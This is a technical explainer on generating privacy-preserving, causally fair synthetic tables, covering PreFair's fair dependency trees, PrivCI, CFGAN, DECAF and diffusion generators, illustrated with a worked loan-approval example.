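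The generator fills in the rows one column at a time. It groups the rows that agree on the neighbouring columns it has already filled, and calculates how many people in each group should have each value. It assigns the whole-number part of each count directly, distributes the leftover fractions at random, and shuffles the values within the group. Drawing every row independently would add error. In the census example, the model's counts for the three labour-force categories were 290.9, 436.9 and 254.6. The column-by-column method produced 291, 437 and 254 people, and independent draws produced 262, 468 and 252.

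### Fair trees

Pujol and colleagues call a dependency tree fair if every directed path from a protected attribute to an outcome passes through an admissible attribute, however the tree's edges are directed. A tree has only one path between any two attributes, and its edges can always be directed so that this path runs from the protected attribute to the outcome. A tree is therefore fair exactly when every path between a protected attribute and an outcome contains an admissible attribute.

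The four columns of the loan table can form 16 different trees. Five of them are fair when education is the only admissible attribute. One has education at the centre with the other three columns attached to it, and the other four are chains in which education lies somewhere between sex and approval. A fair tree exists whenever the publisher accepts at least one column as admissible, because attaching every other column to that one gives a fair tree. If the publisher accepts none, no tree is fair, because every spanning tree connects sex to approval by some path.

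The definition covers every choice of directions because the order in which the generator fills in the columns determines the arrows. Each column depends on the neighbours that were filled in before it, so arrows run from earlier columns to later ones. A publisher who started with approval would get different arrows from one who started with sex, even with the same tree.

#### Why a fair tree gives a justifiably fair distribution

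K is any set that includes all the admissible attributes, and we intervene on both K and the protected attribute. The path between the protected attribute and the outcome contains an admissible attribute α, and the full version of PreFair distinguishes three cases.

- The path runs straight through α, as in S→A→Y. The intervention deletes the arrow into α and breaks the path.
- Both arrows next to α point into it, as in S→A←Y. The intervention deletes both of them.
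- Both arrows point away from α, as in S←A→Y. The arrow into S disappears because the proof also intervenes on S. On a longer path the arrows around α could all survive, but α is then the middle of a fork, and holding it fixed blocks the path.

The protected attribute and the outcome are therefore d-separated given K in every case. The generated data obey the Markov property of the directed tree, so the two columns are independent given K in the graph after the intervention. A rule by Judea Pearl then implies that changing the protected attribute doesn't affect the outcome once K is fixed.

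When two arrows point into α, justifiable fairness and conditional independence can differ, as they did in the college example. If a generator filled in sex and approval before education, the data would count as justifiably fair, but approval could still depend on sex among people with the same education. Filling in the columns outwards from a single starting point avoids this, because each new column then has only one neighbour already filled. With this order, a fair tree also makes the outcome independent of the protected attribute given the admissible attributes.

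#### What the arrows mean

All these interventions are made on a graph whose arrows reflect the order in which a program filled in the columns. Pujol and colleagues acknowledge that "the graphical model is not a causal graph" and say that they rely only on the graphical properties of justifiable fairness. They do not claim to preserve the real world's causal structure or to impose another. They aim for a distribution from which nobody could infer that the protected attribute causes the outcome through a forbidden path.

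The publisher must therefore supply the columns' roles but not the causal arrows between them. The loan table's causal graph could not serve as the dependency tree anyway, because its four links, S–A, A–Y, S–X and X–Y, form a loop when one ignores their directions. Any tree has to omit at least one of these links, and PreFair determines which omissions are acceptable.

### Why the best fair tree is hard to find

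Fair trees are easy to construct, but a good one should also preserve as much association as possible. Finding the fair tree with the highest total score is NP-hard even without privacy noise, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

Pujol and colleagues argue for this by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a search for a fair tree. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause has three terms, such as "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃". The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true term.

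Each variable becomes a protected column linked to two inadmissible columns, one for the variable and one for its negation. The tree is supposed to keep only one of these links, and the term still linked to the protected column counts as false. Each clause becomes a group of columns that contains an outcome and two admissible attributes.

The groups are built from smaller units with two terms each. Each term has a link with a score of 2 to a shared admissible column and a link with a score of 1 to a common output. The tree with the highest total keeps both of the stronger links but only one of the weaker ones, because keeping all four would close a loop. One term then reaches the output directly, and the other reaches it only through the admissible column. Joining two units gives a group with three terms, and the admissible columns can block at most two of them. The third has an open route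 to the outcome, so the tree is fair only if that term has no open route to a protected column, which means the term is true. A fair tree with a total of 22m + 2n, for m clauses and n variables, should then correspond to a solution.

This construction does not quite work as published. A tree on its 8m + 3n columns has 8m + 3n − 1 links, but the required total includes 10m + n links, which is too many for a tree if the formula has at least as many clauses as variables.

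The conclusion still holds, because a different translation works. It starts from any connected network of N nodes in which some nodes are protected columns, some are outcomes and the rest are inadmissible. Each linked pair scores 1, every other pair scores 0, and an added admissible column scores 0 with everything. Columns can have these scores if, for example, each linked pair shares its own coin toss and each column records all the tosses it shares. In a fair tree, protected columns can connect to outcomes only through the admissible column, so the tree's total score is at most N − 2. It can reach N − 2 exactly when the network can be split into two connected parts, one with all the protected columns and one with all the outcomes. Deciding whether such a split exists is a known NP-complete problem.

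### The exhaustive search

Pujol and colleagues offer two algorithms. One, Exponential-PreFair, searches for the best fair tree by exploring partial trees in order of cost.

1. Measure the score of every pair of columns with normally distributed noise.
2. Turn scores into costs by subtracting each from the highest score, so that strongly associated pairs are cheap.
3. Start a queue with a partial tree that has no edges.
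4. Take the cheapest partial tree from the queue. If it connects all the columns, return it.
5. Otherwise, add to the queue every version of it with one more edge, leaving out edges that close a loop or open a path between a protected attribute and an outcome that avoids the admissible attributes. Return to step 4.

Edge penalties are never negative, so adding an edge cannot lower a partial tree's total penalty. The first complete tree to reach the front of the queue is therefore the fair tree with the lowest total penalty. Since all spanning trees have the same number of edges, it is also the fair tree with the highest total of the scores the algorithm uses. If those scores contain noise, the tree is still fair but may not be the best one for the real data.

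In the worst case, the search has to consider every spanning tree, and a table with d columns has d^(d−2) of them. The loan table has 16 spanning trees. Adult has 14 columns and about 57 trillion trees, and a larger census dataset that Pujol and colleagues use has 41 columns and about 10⁶³ trees.

The search also makes heavy use of the privacy budget. It may take exponentially many steps, and making a private choice at each one would use too much of the budget, so it measures all d(d − 1)/2 scores once and reuses them. For 14 columns, it makes 91 noisy measurements, while MST makes only 13 private choices. If these measurements used a third of the budget at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise would be about 23 people per score for the loan table and 88 for a table with 14 columns.

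The printed listing of the algorithm has the fraction in the noise level upside down, so anyone implementing it should use the version from the proof in the appendix. There, the standard deviation for r pairs is √(r/(2ρ)), where ρ is the share of the budget for this step. With the printed fraction, the noise for the loan table would be about 0.02 people, which offers practically no privacy.

### The greedy algorithm

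Greedy-PreFair makes one change to MST. Before choosing any pairs, it deletes every edge from an outcome to a column that is neither an outcome nor admissible. It then runs the same private version of Kruskal's algorithm on the remaining edges.

Any path from an outcome to a protected attribute has to leave the group of outcomes, and the only remaining edges out of that group lead to admissible attributes. Every tree the algorithm can produce is therefore fair, whichever pairs the exponential mechanism picks, although a small privacy budget can lead to a tree that preserves little. Which edges are deleted depends only on the column roles, so the deletion uses none of the budget, and the privacy proof is the same as for MST. Computing the pair scores takes time proportional to d², and choosing the edges takes d − 1 steps.

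The rule is stricter than the definition of a fair tree. In the loan table, it deletes S–Y and X–Y, so approval can have only education as a neighbour. This excludes two of the five fair trees, including the one with the highest score. The algorithm picks A–Y, S–A and S–X, which total 0.712, while the best fair tree totals 0.824. In an example by Pujol and colleagues with five columns from Adult, the greedy total is 24 and the best is 30.

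In return, the publisher gets the independence rule that Capuchin enforces on existing records. Because only admissible attributes connect the outcomes to the rest of the tree, each outcome is independent of all protected and inadmissible attributes jointly, given the admissible ones. The other fair trees guarantee only that each outcome is independent of the protected attributes.

Without noise, the greedy algorithm is optimal when every column is protected, admissible or an outcome. Pujol and colleagues call such a table saturated. In a fair tree for a saturated table, every neighbour of an outcome must be admissible or another outcome, because any other neighbour would be protected. The deleted edges therefore appear in no fair tree, and Kruskal's algorithm finds the best tree among the remaining edges. The loan table is not saturated because postcode is neither admissible nor protected.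 If the publisher also declared postcode protected, 0.712 would be the highest possible total.

Pujol and colleagues note that their approach also applies to other generators that sample from a graphical model, if one changes how those generators select marginals. This matters because AIM, a successor to MST, produces more useful data at the same ε, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic tables. AIM repeatedly measures whichever marginal most reduces the model's error. Its marginals can include more than two columns, so the greedy rule would have to exclude any that combines an outcome with an inadmissible or protected column. Ghahramanpour and Milani list constraints on models more complex than trees among the open problems.

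### Checking the path at each step

PrivCI, which Ghahramanpour and Milani published in March 2026, relaxes the greedy rule. It starts with all edges as candidates. Before each choice, it excludes any that would close a loop or create a path with no admissible attribute between a protected attribute and an outcome. The exponential mechanism then chooses among the rest. PrivCI splits the privacy budget into three equal parts, as MST does. The check uses no additional budget because it relies only on the column roles and the edges already chosen.

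The procedure can always complete the tree. An edge to an admissible column never creates a forbidden path, so while parts of the tree remain unconnected, at least one permitted edge can join two of them.

When run on the loan table without noise, PrivCI first selects the edges A–Y and X–Y. The second edge links postcode to approval, which is harmless as long as postcode has no link to sex. S–A and S–X come next, with equal scores. PrivCI rejects S–X because it would complete the path from sex through postcode to approval, and selects S–A instead. The total score is 0.824, the same as for the exhaustive search.

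PrivCI does not always find the best fair tree, because an early choice can rule out better ones. Suppose the scores were 0.30 for S–X, 0.29 for X–Y, 0.28 each for S–A and A–X, and 0.01 for A–Y. PrivCI would start with S–X, which rules out X–Y. Approval (Y) could then join the tree only through A–Y, for a total of 0.59. The best fair tree consists of S–A, A–X and X–Y, with a total of 0.85. Since the general problem is NP-hard, every fast algorithm probably misses the best tree in some cases. Ghahramanpour and Milani offer no guarantee about how close PrivCI comes to the best tree, but in their experiments it usually found higher-scoring trees than Greedy-PreFair.

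### Two fair versions of the loan table

The greedy tree and the higher-scoring one lead to different releases. Fitting a distribution to each without noise and scoring all six pairs again gives the following:

| Pair | Original table | Greedy PreFair: A–Y, S–A, S–X | Exhaustive PreFair and PrivCI: A–Y, X–Y, S–A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and approval (A–Y) | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Postcode and approval (X–Y) | 0.312 | 0.012 | 0.312 |
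| Sex and education (S–A) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sex and postcode (S–X) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.019 |
| Sex and approval (S–Y) | 0.12 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Education and postcode (A–X) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.097 |

The generator preserves the three pairs it measures and derives the others from them. Each column of the loan table is split evenly between its two values, so the score of an unmeasured pair is the product of the scores along the path between its columns. For sex and approval, this is 0.2 × 0.312 = 0.0624 in both releases. The parity gap equals this score, so it is about half the original 0.12. The conditional gap given education is zero in both releases.

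The greedy release has the same expected counts as the table that Capuchin's independent coupling produced, in which approval depends only on education. In the other release, approval also depends on postcode. The approval rate for people with a degree is 0.784 in well-off areas and 0.5 in poorer ones, and for people without a degree it is 0.5 and 0.216. These rates are close to the original 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, but synthetic men and women with the same education are now equally likely to live in a well-off area.

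These results describe the distributions, and a finite table drawn from them will deviate. In the greedy release, the generator shuffles 328 approvals among 500 people with a degree, regardless of sex. Chance alone then typically produces a conditional gap of about 0.04 at each level of education, in favour of men or women, which is not much smaller than the 0.06 in the original records. A publisher can shrink the chance gap by generating more rows from the same fitted model.

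The forbidden route runs from sex to postcode to approval, and each tree removes a different link. The greedy tree removes the link between postcode and approval. The higher-scoring tree removes the link between sex and postcode but keeps the one between postcode and approval, so a model trained on its synthetic data can learn to favour well-off postcodes. In the real population, men are still more likely than women to live in those postcodes.

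## How causal generators remove an influence by cutting arrows

PreFair can ignore the direction of causes because it only controls which pairs of columns a generator measures. A second family of methods starts from a causal graph, which experts draw or an algorithm estimates from the data, and treats its arrows as real causes. These methods learn how each column depends on its parents, change only the dependence that the publisher objects to, and generate rows from the altered model. Unlike any dependency tree, they can use all four arrows of the loan table's graph.

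### Changing the outcome's probability table

*A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) describes an early method of this kind. The method stores each column's dependence on its parents as a table of conditional probabilities, such as the four approval rates in the loan example. Before changing anything, it measures how much of the protected attribute's effect travels along forbidden paths.

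This quantity, the path-specific effect, compares two interventions. One sets everyone's sex to 0. The other passes the value 1 along the forbidden paths and 0 along the rest. For the postcode route, the second intervention gives an approval rate of

Σ P(A = a | S = 0) × P(X = x | S = 1) × P(Y = 1 | a, x) = 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.50,

where the sum runs over all values a and x. The first intervention gives 0.44, so the effect is 0.06. In other words, women's approval rate would rise by 0.06 if they lived where men live but kept their own education. A direct arrow from sex to approval would get its own measurement, and the two effects need not add up to their joint effect.

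Zhang and colleagues speak of discrimination when an effect exceeds a threshold τ. They cite 0.05 as the threshold in British sex-discrimination legislation of 1975, which the postcode route would just exceed. To remove the excess, they look for a new approval table that changes the data as little as possible. They minimise

Σ (P′(v) − P(v))²,

where v runs over all possible rows, P is the original distribution and P′ the new one. The constraints are that no forbidden effect exceeds τ in either direction and that the new entries are valid probabilities. This is a quadratic programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The other columns keep their original tables, and the program draws new rows from the result. Zhang and colleagues change only the outcome's table because a later model learns how the outcome depends on the other columns, so the model will pick up the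 change.

Solving this programme for the loan table gives the following approval rates:

| Applicants | Original | τ = 0.05 | τ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, well-off area | 0.8 | 0.784 | 0.702 |
| Degree, poorer area | 0.5 | 0.522 | 0.632 |
| No degree, well-off area | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.301 |
| No degree, poorer area | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.347 |

With the threshold at 0.05, the repair removes only the excess above it, and the conditional gap stays at about 0.05. Even with a threshold close to zero, postcode keeps some influence, because a well-off postcode now helps people with a degree and hurts people without one. These influences cancel when averaged over women's levels of education, so the path-specific effect is zero. Men still have an advantage of 0.014 among people with a degree, and women have an advantage of 0.009 among those without one.

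The last column also shows a side effect on the influence of education, which nobody had objected to. A degree originally added 0.3 to the chance of approval everywhere, but now adds 0.4 in well-off areas and 0.285 in poorer ones. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, criticise fairness constraints for such changes. When they fitted a linear model with five variables under two published constraints on path-specific effects, each constraint changed, by a different amount, the strength of an arrow that nobody considered unfair. They see no obvious reason to prefer one change over another.

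#### When the data cannot determine the effect

Suppose education also influenced where people live, which adds the arrow A→X. The arrow S→A would then begin both a permitted path, S→A→Y, and a forbidden one, S→A→X→Y. Measuring the forbidden effect would require a person's education under S = 1 for its influence on postcode, and their education under S = 0 for its influence on approval. No record contains one person's education under both values of S, so the data cannot determine the effect, even with a correct graph. A column in education's position is called a recanting witness.

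Zhang and colleagues resolve this case by deleting the arrow into the outcome from each parent that lies on a forbidden path from the recanting witness, here X→Y. The publisher removes the whole influence without measuring how much discrimination there was. Later generators use such deletions as their main tool.

### CFGAN's paired generators

Probability tables need enough records for every combination of parent values, so Zhang and colleagues reduced each column of the Adult dataset to two values. Neural networks can replace the tables and generalize across similar combinations.

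A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into artificial rows, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a row is real. Training looks for

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real row. The discriminator gets better at telling real from artificial rows, and the generator gets better at producing rows that pass as real.

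An ordinary generator produces all the columns at once, so it has no arrows to examine. In *CausalGAN*, Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017) split the generator into smaller networks connected according to a causal graph. They were generating images of faces and wanted to intervene on labels such as whether the person has a moustache. They proved that a generator built this way can reproduce both the original data and the effects of interventions if the graph is right, the generator matches the data's distribution exactly, and every combination of values is possible in that distribution.

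*Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses this design in a fair generator called CFGAN. CFGAN has two generators that share network parameters and random inputs. One imitates the real data and produces the released data. The other simulates an intervention on the protected attribute, sex, so the network that generates sex outputs a fixed 1 or 0 instead of a random value.

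Each generator has its own discriminator. The first compares artificial rows with real ones. The second receives only outcomes from the interventional generator and predicts whether sex was set to 1 or 0. If its predictions are no better than chance, sex has no effect on the outcome. A weight λ determines how much the second discriminator counts in training.

To target the postcode route alone, the interventional generator gives the education network the value 0 for sex in both runs, and gives the postcode network 1 in one run and 0 in the other. With the original loan table, the two runs would have approval rates of 0.50 and 0.44. Training then adjusts the shared parameters to bring the two rates together, which also changes the released data.

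CFGAN keeps every arrow and instead penalises an unwanted effect, while the first discriminator trains the generator to reproduce the original data, including that effect. These two aims conflict if the data are unfair, so the fairness of the release depends on λ and on how well training went. The penalty also doesn't determine which link weakens, so training could reduce the effect of sex on postcode, the effect of postcode on approval, or both.

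For fairness within a subgroup, CFGAN first generates ordinary rows, then selects the random inputs that produced members of the subgroup and feeds those inputs to the interventional generator. Xu and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), which proposes a competing method, disputes the label because it says CFGAN addresses interventions rather than counterfactuals. It also says that CFGAN has no theoretical guarantee and is hard to train because of its two simultaneous contests.

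### DECAF's networks

*DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) first trains a generator on the original data, including all its discrimination. The publisher cuts arrows only when generating the synthetic data for release.

DECAF gives each column its own small network, which receives the values of that column's parents and some random noise:

X̂ᵢ = Gᵢ(parents of X̂ᵢ, Zᵢ).

Here X̂ᵢ is the artificial value of column i, Gᵢ is the column's network and Zᵢ is the noise. For the loan table, the sex network receives only noise. The education and postcode networks each receive sex and noise, and the approval network receives education, postcode and noise. The program runs the networks in causal order, generating each parent before its children. Because of the noise, the same inputs can produce different outputs. For instance, given a degree and a well-off postcode, a well-trained approval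 network should output 1 in 80% of draws.

A single discriminator evaluates complete rows, and its output is used to train all the column networks together. Van Breugel and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the graph fits the data, the networks are flexible enough, and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Real training meets these conditions only approximately.

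#### Replacing a parent with a surrogate value

To cut an arrow, DECAF gives the child's network a surrogate value in place of the real parent. In the version that Golob and colleagues describe, the program draws this value from the parent column's overall distribution, independently of the rest of the row. If the publisher cuts X→Y in the loan table, DECAF could generate a woman's row as follows:

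1. The sex network outputs 0.
2. The education network receives sex = 0 and outputs 1, so she has a degree.
3. The postcode network receives sex = 0 and outputs 0, so the published row places her in a poorer area.
4. The approval network receives education = 1 and a random postcode, which is 1 half the time. Her chance of approval is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The published postcode does not change, and any other network that uses postcode still receives the real value. Tang and colleagues, who use the same technique to compute fair predictions, call it an edge intervention. An ordinary intervention, such as do(X = 1), would instead change the postcode column and everything that depends on it.

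After the cut, the approval network receives nothing that depends on sex except education. The synthetic approvals are therefore independent of sex and postcode given education, even if the network learned its approval rates badly. CFGAN's penalty does not guarantee this. The cut happens after training, so a publisher can generate several releases with different cuts from one trained model. Implementations may differ in detail, however, since *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* found the published code incomplete and the method open to several interpretations.

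#### The choice of surrogate

The surrogate can also be a fixed value. Passing a well-off postcode for everyone would give scores of 0.8 with a degree and 0.5 without one, while a poorer postcode would give 0.5 and 0.2. Either choice produces a parity gap of 0.06, because education and postcode contribute separately to approval.

The choice of surrogate affects the gap when the contributions of area and degree interact. Suppose a degree counted only in well-off areas, with an approval probability of 0.2 + 0.6AX. The gap would be 0.12 with a well-off surrogate, zero with a poorer one and 0.06 with a random one. All three releases would have no conditional gap given education, so the fairness criterion cannot be used to choose between them.

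Tang and colleagues propose choosing the values that give the least advantaged people the best average prediction. In the original loan table, this would mean treating everyone as a resident of a well-off area. Women's average score would then be 0.62 instead of 0.44, and men's would be 0.68. A lender with a fixed number of loans could not approve that many applicants, but could still rank them by score.

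### Which arrows to cut

Van Breugel and colleagues derive the cuts for three definitions of fairness from d-separation. The cuts depend on the outcome's Markov boundary, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For the loan table, the boundary is education and postcode, and the rules give these results:

| Definition | Arrows to cut | Cut in the loan table | Chance of approval afterwards | Parity gap |
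|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Any arrow between S and Y, and one of the two arrows into each column that both affect | None | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 or 0.2, as before | 0.12 |
| Conditional fairness | Any arrow between Y and a boundary column that is not d-separated from S given the admissible attributes | X→Y | 0.65 with a degree, 0.35 without | 0.06 |
| Demographic parity | Any arrow between Y and a boundary column that is not d-separated from S | A→Y and X→Y | 0.5 for everyone | 0 |

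Fairness through unawareness requires only that a model not use the protected attribute itself. The rule about shared effects is needed because a column affected by both the protected attribute and the outcome is a collider. For example, if sex and approval both affected a customer's credit limit, sex would help a model that uses the credit limit to predict approval.

Golob and colleagues describe the same three definitions using directed paths. For them, unawareness means cutting the arrow S→Y, conditional fairness means cutting every directed path from S to Y that avoids the admissible attributes, and demographic parity means cutting every directed path from S to Y. Van Breugel and colleagues also give path versions in an appendix. Both descriptions give the same routes for the loan table, but they can differ in other graphs.

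In the invented college described earlier, qualifications affect admission, and gender affects it only through department, which is admissible. The path description therefore requires no cut. The d-separation rule, however, cuts the arrow from qualifications to admission, because gender and qualifications are associated among people in the same department. This cut makes admission independent of gender within each department, but it also removes the direct effect of qualifications.

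The descriptions can also give different results for demographic parity. Suppose the protected attribute were religion, and region of birth affected both religion and postcode. Postcode would then be associated with religion without any directed path between them. Under the path description, postcode would still influence approval, so religious groups would still have different approval rates. The d-separation rule would cut that influence. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nothing causes the protected attribute, which is more plausible for sex than for religion.

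Applying the path description removes the causal effect of the protected attribute, in line with the graph theorem of Salimi and colleagues. Applying the d-separation rules removes a statistical association, as demographic parity and conditional fairness literally require.

A path description also does not specify whether to cut S→X or X→Y, which is the choice on which the two PreFair trees differ. DECAF's rules cut X→Y, the arrow into the outcome, so a model trained on the released data does not learn to favour well-off postcodes.

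### The loan table after the cut

With the correct graph and education as the only admissible attribute, conditional fairness cuts X→Y. If the networks have learned the original distribution exactly, the expected counts are these:

| Sex | Education | Postcode | Applicants | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Degree | Well-off | 180 | 144 | 117 |
| Man | Degree | Poorer | 120 | 60 | 78 |
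| Man | No degree | Well-off | 120 | 60 | 42 |
| Man | No degree | Poorer | 80 | 16 | 28 |
| Woman | Degree | Well-off | 80 | 64 | 52 |
| Woman | Degree | Poorer | 120 | 60 | 78 |
| Woman | No degree | Well-off | 120 | 60 | 42 |
| Woman | No degree | Poorer | 180 | 36 | 63 |

The number of applicants in each row is unchanged, so the release still shows where men and women live and how many have degrees. The total number of approvals is still 500.

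A model that learns this table exactly gives a score of 0.65 to anyone with a degree and 0.35 to anyone without one. Among real applicants, 60% of men and 40% of women have a degree, so the average scores are 0.53 for men and 0.47 for women. The parity gap is 0.06, all of it through education, and the conditional gap is zero.

These scores differ slightly from the 0.656 and 0.344 of PreFair's greedy tree, where the effect of a degree includes degree holders' better postcodes. DECAF's random surrogate gives degree holders the same mix of postcodes as everyone else, so their score of 0.65 is the approval rate under the intervention do(A = 1). A causal graph lets the publisher keep the effect of education without the small postcode advantage. The difference would be larger if education and postcode were more closely associated.

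### Combinations the network never saw

A drawback of cutting an arrow after training is that the child's network can receive combinations of values that never occurred in the data, because the surrogate is unrelated to the other parents. The Adult dataset, for example, has a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife". If a publisher cuts the arrow from sex to income, the income network will sometimes receive "husband" together with "female".

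The approval network has at least 240 examples of each of the four combinations of education and postcode in the loan table. Suppose instead that all 500 degree holders lived in well-off areas and everyone else lived in poorer ones. The data would determine an approval rate of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, but would contain no evidence about degree holders in poorer areas. After the cut, half the degree holders would have that combination. Depending on the approval rate the network produced for them, the score for all degree holders could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9. Two networks that fit the original data equally well could produce very different rates.

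Such guesses leave the cut in place, since approval still depends only on education, but they can make the effect of education wrong. The errors also spread to any columns that depend on approval. Golob and colleagues use this to explain why, in their tests, cutting an arrow in a trained generator reduced predictive accuracy more than excluding a pair from a marginal-based one.

A publisher could avoid unseen combinations by training a new approval network on education alone, but would have to retrain for every new set of cuts. The approval rates in the loan table would also be 0.656 and 0.344, because education's estimated effect would again include part of postcode's effect.

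### Cutting arrows in diffusion models

In September 2026, Golob and colleagues tested whether cutting arrows as DECAF does requires a GAN. Their causal diffusion generator keeps one network per column but trains each network to predict noise instead of training it against a discriminator.

Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *TabSCM*, give the details for a similar design. To train the network for a numerical column, they take a real value x₀ and mix it with random noise e:

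xₜ = √āₜ × x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) × e.

The number āₜ shrinks as the step t increases, so later steps contain less of the real value and more noise. The network h receives xₜ, t and the real values of the column's parents, and learns to predict the noise by minimising the average of

(e − h(xₜ, parents, t))².

The program generates a value by starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise step by step, guided by the parents' artificial values. Jacob and colleagues use decision trees for categorical columns and directly estimate the distribution of columns without parents. They built TabSCM to generate realistic data and simulate interventions, and did not include any fairness cuts. Each of its models receives only the column's parents, so a publisher could cut an arrow with a surrogate, as in DECAF.

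Some diffusion models use causal information but have no separate arrows that a publisher can cut. The generator in *CausalDiffTab* (2025) models all the columns jointly, and a causal term in its training objective steers it towards a causal structure found in the data. None of its networks takes only one column's parents as input, so a publisher has no separate input to replace.

Golob and colleagues also trained private versions of their GAN and diffusion generators, using a method that limits each record's influence on the networks and adds noise. Cutting the arrows uses no further privacy budget if the surrogates come from the generator's own output, because it doesn't use the real records again.

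### Excluding pairs in marginal-based generators

Marginal-based generators such as MST have no arrows, so Golob and colleagues translate each fairness definition into a rule about undirected paths. The program checks each pair of attributes before the generator measures it and excludes any pair that would complete a forbidden path, as PrivCI does for conditional fairness. Golob and colleagues add unawareness, which excludes only the pair S–Y, and demographic parity, which allows no path between S and Y. They apply the rules to MST and two other private generators, PrivBayes and PrivSyn.

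The exclusion happens before the generator fits its model, so the generator never has to estimate probabilities for combinations of values absent from the data. But to satisfy demographic parity, it must leave some columns unconnected, because every spanning tree contains a path from sex to approval. On the loan table without noise, the procedure would select A–Y and X–Y, after which it could not connect sex to any other column. Synthetic men and women would have the same distributions of education and postcode and the same approval rate of 0.5, while approval would still depend on education and postcode.

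DECAF reaches demographic parity on the same table by cutting both arrows into approval. Its release would keep the real differences in education and postcode between men and women, but approval would be random, with the same probability for everyone. Both releases have a parity gap of zero, but a lender's model trained on the earlier release would favour applicants with degrees and well-off postcodes, while one trained on DECAF's would treat all applicants the same.

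## From a fair table to fair predictions about real people

A lender who trains a model on a release will apply it to real applicants, whose records no generator has edited. The marginal-based release that leaves sex unconnected to every other column has a parity gap of zero. A model trained on it scores applicants with a degree and a well-off postcode at 0.784, those with one of the two at 0.5, and those with neither at 0.216. Among real applicants, men have degrees and well-off postcodes more often than women, so their average score is 0.557, compared with 0.443 for women. This gap of 0.114 is almost as large as the 0.12 in the original records.

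Salimi and colleagues describe repaired training data as "a sample from a hypothetical fair world". The lender's model is trained on this data but makes predictions about real people, so extending a guarantee about the released data to those predictions requires a further argument.

### The reasonable classifier assumption

Both Capuchin and PreFair connect the released table to later models by assuming a reasonable classifier. For every combination v of the columns it uses, such a classifier satisfies

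P(Ŷ = 1 | v) ≈ P(Y = 1 | v),

where Ŷ is the prediction and the right-hand side comes from the training data. Salimi and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to separate fairness from accuracy. Without it, a classifier could ignore the training data and impose a fixed distribution on its predictions, and no repair of the data could make it fair. Pujol and colleagues also treat the prediction and the training label as interchangeable.

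The assumption doesn't justify that last step. It fixes the score for each combination of column values, but not how many men and women have each combination. The lender's model above is reasonable in this sense, since its scores match the release exactly. Its parity gap rises from zero to 0.114 because real men and women differ in education and postcode.

Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) say in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* that a model trained on repaired data is justifiably fair on unseen data "under some mild assumptions". The main assumption, given in the Capuchin paper, is that among people with equal admissible attributes, the protected and inadmissible columns have the same joint distribution in the new population as in the repaired table. Independent coupling meets this condition if the new people come from the same population as the original records, because it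 changes only how these columns relate to the outcome. The MaxSAT and matrix-factorisation repairs meet it approximately.

This condition matters when a classifier has learned the repaired table only approximately, because errors that balance out in the training data may not balance out in a population with a different mix of people. A classifier that has learned a fully repaired table exactly does not need the condition, because its scores depend only on admissible columns for any applicants. Salimi and colleagues suggest also repairing the test data for a stricter guarantee. For a lender, this would mean altering applicants' records before scoring them.

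Their theorem also requires the model to use all the admissible attributes, which a publisher can't enforce. Suppose a lender takes the greedy PreFair release, where approval depends only on education, and trains a model on sex and postcode alone. The model uses sex as a proxy for the missing education column. It gives every man a score of 0.531 and every woman 0.469, so the gap between men and women with the same education is 0.062, slightly more than in the original records.

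### Distributional fairness

*DECAF* defines fairness relative to a population. Let P′ be the distribution of the released data and P the distribution of the people the model will score. P′ is fair with respect to P, under a chosen criterion such as conditional fairness, if the optimal predictor trained on P′ satisfies that criterion when evaluated on P.

Van Breugel and colleagues use the optimal predictor because a publisher may not trust users to care about anything except performance. If the release is fair in this sense, the best-performing model is also fair. The definition assumes enough synthetic rows and a model flexible enough to learn any pattern. A simpler model can fall short of this fairness. For instance, a straight-line model that fits years of education badly may give some weight to sex if sex helps predict the line's errors.

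The requirement would be too easy to meet if models were evaluated on the released table itself. As van Breugel and colleagues point out, a publisher could make any table pass by randomising the protected attribute. Replacing the sex column of the loan table with coin tosses, for example, would remove both the parity gap and the conditional gap from the table. But a model trained on it would still learn the original approval rates from education and postcode, and would reproduce the full 0.12 gap among real applicants.

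#### Proposition 1

The paper's Proposition 1 gives a test for conditional fairness using two graphs, G′ for the release and G for the real population. R is the set of explanatory columns (the admissible attributes). The release is conditionally fair with respect to the real population if every column in the outcome's Markov boundary in G′ is d-separated from the protected attribute in G, given R. Columns in R pass automatically, because only people with the same values of R are compared.

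The proof has two steps:

1. The optimal predictor outputs P′(Y | all other columns). By the definition of the Markov boundary, this equals P′(Y | boundary columns), so the score depends only on the boundary columns.
2. In the real population, R separates each of those columns from the protected attribute. The score is therefore independent of the protected attribute given R.

The second step works because, in a graph, if R blocks every path from sex to each boundary column, it also blocks every path from sex to the whole set. Testing each column separately for statistical independence would not be enough, because two columns can each be unrelated to sex even when sex can be inferred from the two together.

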